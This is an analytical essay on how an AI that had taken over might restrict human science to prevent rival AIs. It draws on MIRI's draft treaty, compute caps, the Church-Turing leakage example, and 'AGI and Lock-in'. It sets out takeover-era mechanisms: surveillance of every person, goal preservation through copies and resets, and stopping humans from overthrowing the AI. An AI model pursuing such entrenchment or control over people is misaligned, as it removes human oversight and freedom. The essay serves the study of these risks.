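The fear writers most often attribute to such an AI is that people will build a rival, as Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, gives preventing "powerful competing AIs" as one reason an AI might kill people deliberately.

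Whether the fear leads to killing depends on how strong the AI is. A commenter on Soares's essay accepted that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but didn't think this was true for a very powerful one. The commenter estimated that even a moderately advanced civilization could use less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion. These figures are guesses, but control plausibly takes a smaller share of an AI's resources as the AI gets stronger. If so, an AI would have the most reason to restrict science just after taking over, when it was least able to enforce the restrictions.

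Neither Soares nor another commenter predicted a custodian AI. Soares expected people to die, and thought it unlikely that they would survive but stay "shackled forever to a low tech level". The commenter thought survival much more likely, but added that an AI could avoid holding people at a low level of technology while giving up little.

A dominant AI could face threats besides a rival AI. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers an institution that runs on AI and dominates the world. It suggests the institution might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a competitor of similar strength, or leaving to settle space on their own. Although these activities are few, a great deal of science could contribute to them.

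### Three places to intervene

Suppose the AI wants to prevent people from building a rival AI. It could let them learn how to build one but stop anyone who tries, stop them from finding or sharing the idea, or take away something they need to find the idea.

| Where the AI acts | What it must watch | What people may still do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the idea | Large groups of computer chips and the programs they run | Study, teach and publish AI research, and use existing AI | Somebody builds the rival with equipment too small to notice, or faster than the AI can respond |
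| The idea itself | Researchers and their papers, code and conversations | Work in other fields, with ordinary computers | Somebody finds the idea in private, or in a field that the AI isn't watching |
| Its preconditions | Chip factories or, in the extreme case, every computer and mathematics class | Anything that doesn't need the missing tool or knowledge | People find a substitute, or old equipment survives |

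The MIRI draft treaty is the most detailed of the human proposals discussed here for preventing superintelligence, and it acts in all three places. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce it. To control use, the treaty would prohibit training any AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, required. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. To control ideas, the treaty would ban conducting, funding, teaching or publishing research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

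The treaty depends mainly on controlling computer chips. Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory onward and locate existing ones. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development based on a limit on computing power.

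An enforcer that acts at several stages can catch later what it missed earlier, though this helps less than multiplying the failure rates suggests. Suppose the AI stops 90% of rediscoveries before the idea spreads, and 99% of attempts to build the machine. If each missed rediscovery led to one attempt, only one rediscovery in 1,000 would end in a rival AI. But people can copy an idea. If each missed rediscovery reached 100 people who each tried once, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded, and about one rediscovery in 16 would end in a rival.

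### Why a ban on one subject would leak

In 1936 three mathematicians published exact definitions of what anyone can calculate by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church, at Princeton, defined it with functions. In one version, the number 3 is an instruction to apply an operation three times, and adding 2 means applying it twice more.

Alan Turing, at Cambridge, described an imaginary machine that moves along a paper tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. To add 3 and 2, the machine could start with three marks, a blank and two marks, then fill in the blank and erase one mark from the end, leaving five. Emil Post, in New York, described a worker who walks along a row of boxes, marking or emptying them according to a list of instructions.

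Turing heard about Church's work before his own paper appeared, and he added an appendix showing that their definitions cover exactly the same calculations. But a censor who had banned Church's kind of function by name would have had no reason to stop Turing's paper, which described a machine with a paper tape.

The example is weaker than it looks, because all three men worked on related questions in mathematical logic, and Post knew of Church's work, though not of Turing's. Banning all of mathematical logic a few years earlier might have stopped all three. But that ban would probably have missed Konrad Zuse, a German engineer who wanted to escape tedious structural calculations. He had a programmable computer working by 1941, apparently without having heard of Turing's paper. A censor who wanted to prevent computers, and not just the theory of computation, would have had to watch engineers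 as well.

An AI that understood every field could do better than a censor with a list of banned subjects, because it could recognize the same idea in different forms. Turing saw within months that his definition of computability matched Church's, and a capable AI could presumably see the match as soon as it read both papers. But it would have to read everything, including private notes, because it could not know in advance which field the idea would come from. People might lose all their privacy, even if they stayed free to work on most subjects.

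Scher and colleagues face the same difficulty with AI research. They consider today's methods the most urgent concern, but leave open restricting others that seem likely to lead to superintelligence, such as brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms and connectomics (the mapping of connections in the brain). They want the rules to do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the rules may have to be fairly broad within it. Connectomics is already a branch of neuroscience, so it would be hard to confine the rules to AI.

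The number of people to watch grows quickly as the restrictions widen. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. An enforcer could regularly interview 5,000 people, but watching tens of millions would require a vast automated system, which no human inspectorate has but a custodian AI might.

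New ideas can also weaken controls on use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. Sixteen H100 chips would need roughly two to four years to train an AI that takes 10²⁴ operations. After two years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable AI in about three to five months. An enforcer who controlled only the chips would therefore have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers. Some advances come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, brought about two years' worth of progress by itself.

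AI research may also stop depending on human experts. Scher (2026) warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that once AI systems can do the research, anyone with a capable system and enough computing power could continue it. A custodian would then have to control people's access to other AIs, including any surviving copies from before it took power.

### When stopping the machine is enough

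The argument for narrow restriction is that an idea threatens a custodian AI only when somebody builds something with it. Physics students can learn how nuclear fission works almost anywhere, and governments rely mainly on controlling nuclear material. According to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Monitoring everyone who understands fission would take far more equipment. Monitoring facilities has not always been enough, since Iraq ran a secret weapons program while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

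AI chips currently have an even narrower bottleneck. Scher and colleagues report that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory they need. Inspectors can also tell AI chips from those in phones. A custodian that controlled a few dozen factories could therefore limit how many AI chips people had without restricting most of their other technology.

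Controls on building can work even when the research is almost undetectable. Scher cites a finding that around half of the innovations behind two leading AI models needed so little computing power that no known method could reliably detect the work. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. Anyone trying to build a powerful rival would eventually need a lot of equipment to test which of their ideas worked at scale, and that would make them easier to catch.

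Stopping only construction works if the AI can notice a project and end it before it is finished. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke their proposed treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to react. The researchers chose to keep the chips for their benefits and accepted that a violator could move faster.

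If an idea is dangerous with ordinary equipment, the AI has almost no time to intervene between its discovery and its use. A person who finds a way to break a common cipher could write the program in an afternoon and run it on a laptop. To stop that at the point of use, the AI would have to watch every computer. Replacing the cipher would be much less intrusive, so a capable AI would probably do that wherever it could. The remaining danger is from ideas that need only ordinary equipment and are hard to defend against, like the easy atomic bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment. For those, the AI has to prevent the discovery or accept the risk.

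AI itself might become such an idea. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, Yudkowsky could not see how any law would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". He made an exception for somebody with magical powers or "an utterly unshakeable regime". A custodian AI would be close to that exception, so the failure of human laws would not prove that its restrictions must fail too.

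The argument for narrow restriction also depends on how far ahead the AI stays. If it keeps improving, more of what people could build becomes harmless to it, so it can allow more. But Salib argues that AIs will not want to improve themselves, because their successors might threaten them. An AI that did not improve could stay ahead only by preventing people from advancing. Similarly, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a dominant institution might rely on a less effective kind of AI because its goals were more stable, and then have to stop everyone else from developing more effective kinds.

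### Could the enforcement last?

Human enforcers can fail because they get old, change their minds or lose wars. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove most of these causes of failure. They think an institution built from such AIs could pursue a fixed goal for millions of years and perhaps trillions. One of their examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

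The institution would start by storing its goal as data, or as a whole AI that understands it. Copies in many places would protect the goal from fires and earthquakes, and error correction would protect it from small faults. Suppose each of three computers has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting a calculation wrong, and the institution accepts the majority answer. At least two computers would have to be wrong to cause a mistake. If their faults are independent and any two faulty answers match, the chance of that is about three in a million. With five computers, it falls to about one in 100 million.

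Even a perfectly copied AI has to learn about the world, and learning might change its goals. The institution could therefore frequently reset its AIs to an earlier, tested state. When an AI faced a hard decision, it could start fresh copies of the original, describe the problem differently to each, and let them debate. Copies that had seen less of the troublesome information could supervise those that had seen more.

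The institution would also have to stop people from overthrowing it. If AIs did all the essential work, including running the army and the power stations, people could not bring it down by going on strike. The institution could assign each person an AI to watch them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After one decade at the faster rate, the surveillance would cost about $2.3 trillion a year. The institution also might not need to watch everyone so closely.

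The most important objection for a custodian AI is that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume people have learned to give AIs the goals they intend. They explicitly leave aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. A custodian that came out of a failed attempt to control AI might have confused or conflicting goals. It would have its own reasons to preserve them, and it could copy itself without having to work out how to design a new mind. But it would still need to learn, and learning could change it.

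Majority voting also fails when all the copies share a weakness. If one decision in 10,000 involves an argument that misleads every copy, adding more copies will not bring the error rate below one in 10,000. Describing the problem in different ways might help, but only if the weakness depends on the description. Existing AI models tend to make the same mistakes, and exact copies would presumably share even more of them.

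An institution that feared drift enough could stop investigating new ideas and stop everyone else from doing so too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an extreme case in which it halts philosophy, technology and social change so that its AIs never meet a question they haven't already considered. A custodian might therefore impose wide restrictions both to prevent people from building dangerous things and to avoid hearing ideas that could cause it to drift.

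Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that a civilization could last for millions of years if it stagnated completely. But a civilization that froze its technology too early could not leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. They also worry that a single attack on computer systems could do more damage in a world with one center of power than in one with many. They don't claim that their precautions would stop a more powerful alien civilization.

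They respond to the historical record by arguing that past regimes fell for reasons that would no longer apply. Japan, for example, nearly gave up guns during its long isolation but rearmed after American warships arrived in 1853. A world government would face no such outsiders. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up its guns, but it is fair to say that a world government would avoid this familiar cause of failure. It might still fail in new ways, since nobody has ever built such a system.

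Others are less sure that this kind of permanence has been established. Holden Karnofsky called his own earlier case for very long-lasting societies "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more detailed, but it too argues mainly from what seems technically possible. An enforcer might easily outlast every human government without being permanent. For a 99% chance of lasting a million years, its risk of permanent failure could be no more than about one in 100 million per year, and no experiment could confirm a figure that small.

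### Enforcers that are supposed to stop

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested deliberately building an AI enforcer, which he called an "AI Nanny". It would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to go safely through the Singularity, by which he meant a period of runaway technological change driven by AI. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes a system with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers that could delay the Singularity until people understood it better, or prevent it forever.

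Goertzel's design has rules meant to keep the Nanny from becoming a permanent ruler. According to *Nanny AI*, an online encyclopedia entry, the Nanny would reinterpret its goals when people asked and hand over control to another AI at a set time. But it would also prevent any technology that would hinder it, and these rules could conflict. People who doubted that the Nanny would step down might want technology that could force it to, which the Nanny would have to prevent.

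The entry also reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers on AI risk, argued that making a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence that is reliably good for people. If they are right, the Nanny could not give people more time to solve those problems, because they would need the solutions to build it. Goertzel could reply that a mildly superhuman AI with a limited job should be easier to control than an unlimited one. That is plausible, but even small mistakes could be serious in a global surveillance system.

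The MIRI treaty would leave people in charge, and it would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after years of successful research on giving AIs safe goals, once researchers agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They expect that this could take decades. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments could misuse their powers under the treaty, but they think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny. Scher warns separately that badly designed verification could damage legitimate research or help governments repress their opponents.

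People can change a treaty or withdraw from it, so it is less oppressive than a custodian AI but also less secure. A treaty also has much less to achieve, since it would succeed if it held for thirty years while researchers made AI safe. A custodian that saw people as a threat would never have a reason to release the forbidden knowledge to them, unless it became so strong that the knowledge no longer mattered.

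### What people would lose

If the AI controlled only the use of knowledge, people could still read, teach and argue about almost anything. Under the treaty's rules on training, for example, they would keep existing AI systems and could still train smaller ones for jobs such as medical diagnosis. The main losses would be in experimental science, because researchers often have to build something to learn whether an idea is right. In 1940 physicists could work out the idea of a nuclear reactor by reasoning, but they had to measure carbon to find out whether it would work in one. If people could not run the decisive experiments, some sciences would be left with theories they could not test.

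Suppressing dangerous ideas would mean losing more than those ideas. Rules clear enough for everyone to follow might reveal what the AI was hiding, so it would have a reason to keep them vague. Careful researchers would then avoid even permitted work near the forbidden topics, as some American firms seem to have done after wartime secrecy orders. People would also lose harmless uses that nobody had thought of yet. A ruler who suppressed the theory of computation in 1936 to prevent AI might also have delayed computer weather forecasting and the medical scanners that depend on calculation.

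The harm from removing preconditions varies most. Losing a few kinds of advanced chip would hardly affect a botanist or a historian, but losing all computers would set back nearly every science by decades. Going further would soon conflict with the AI's aim of keeping people alive. Roughly half the world's population depends on food grown with fertilizer made from Haber-Bosch ammonia, which is also a starting point for explosives. The AI could let people keep enough chemistry to run the factories, or it could run the factories itself.

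An AI could keep people well fed and healthy while they understood very little of what kept them alive. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call a civilization locked forever into today's values dystopian. A civilization that also could not learn would be worse by that standard. Its ignorance would also be hard to reverse, because tacit knowledge would disappear with the last people who had practiced the forbidden sciences. If the AI later judged it safe to lift its restrictions, their descendants might have books about chemistry but nobody to teach them how to do it.
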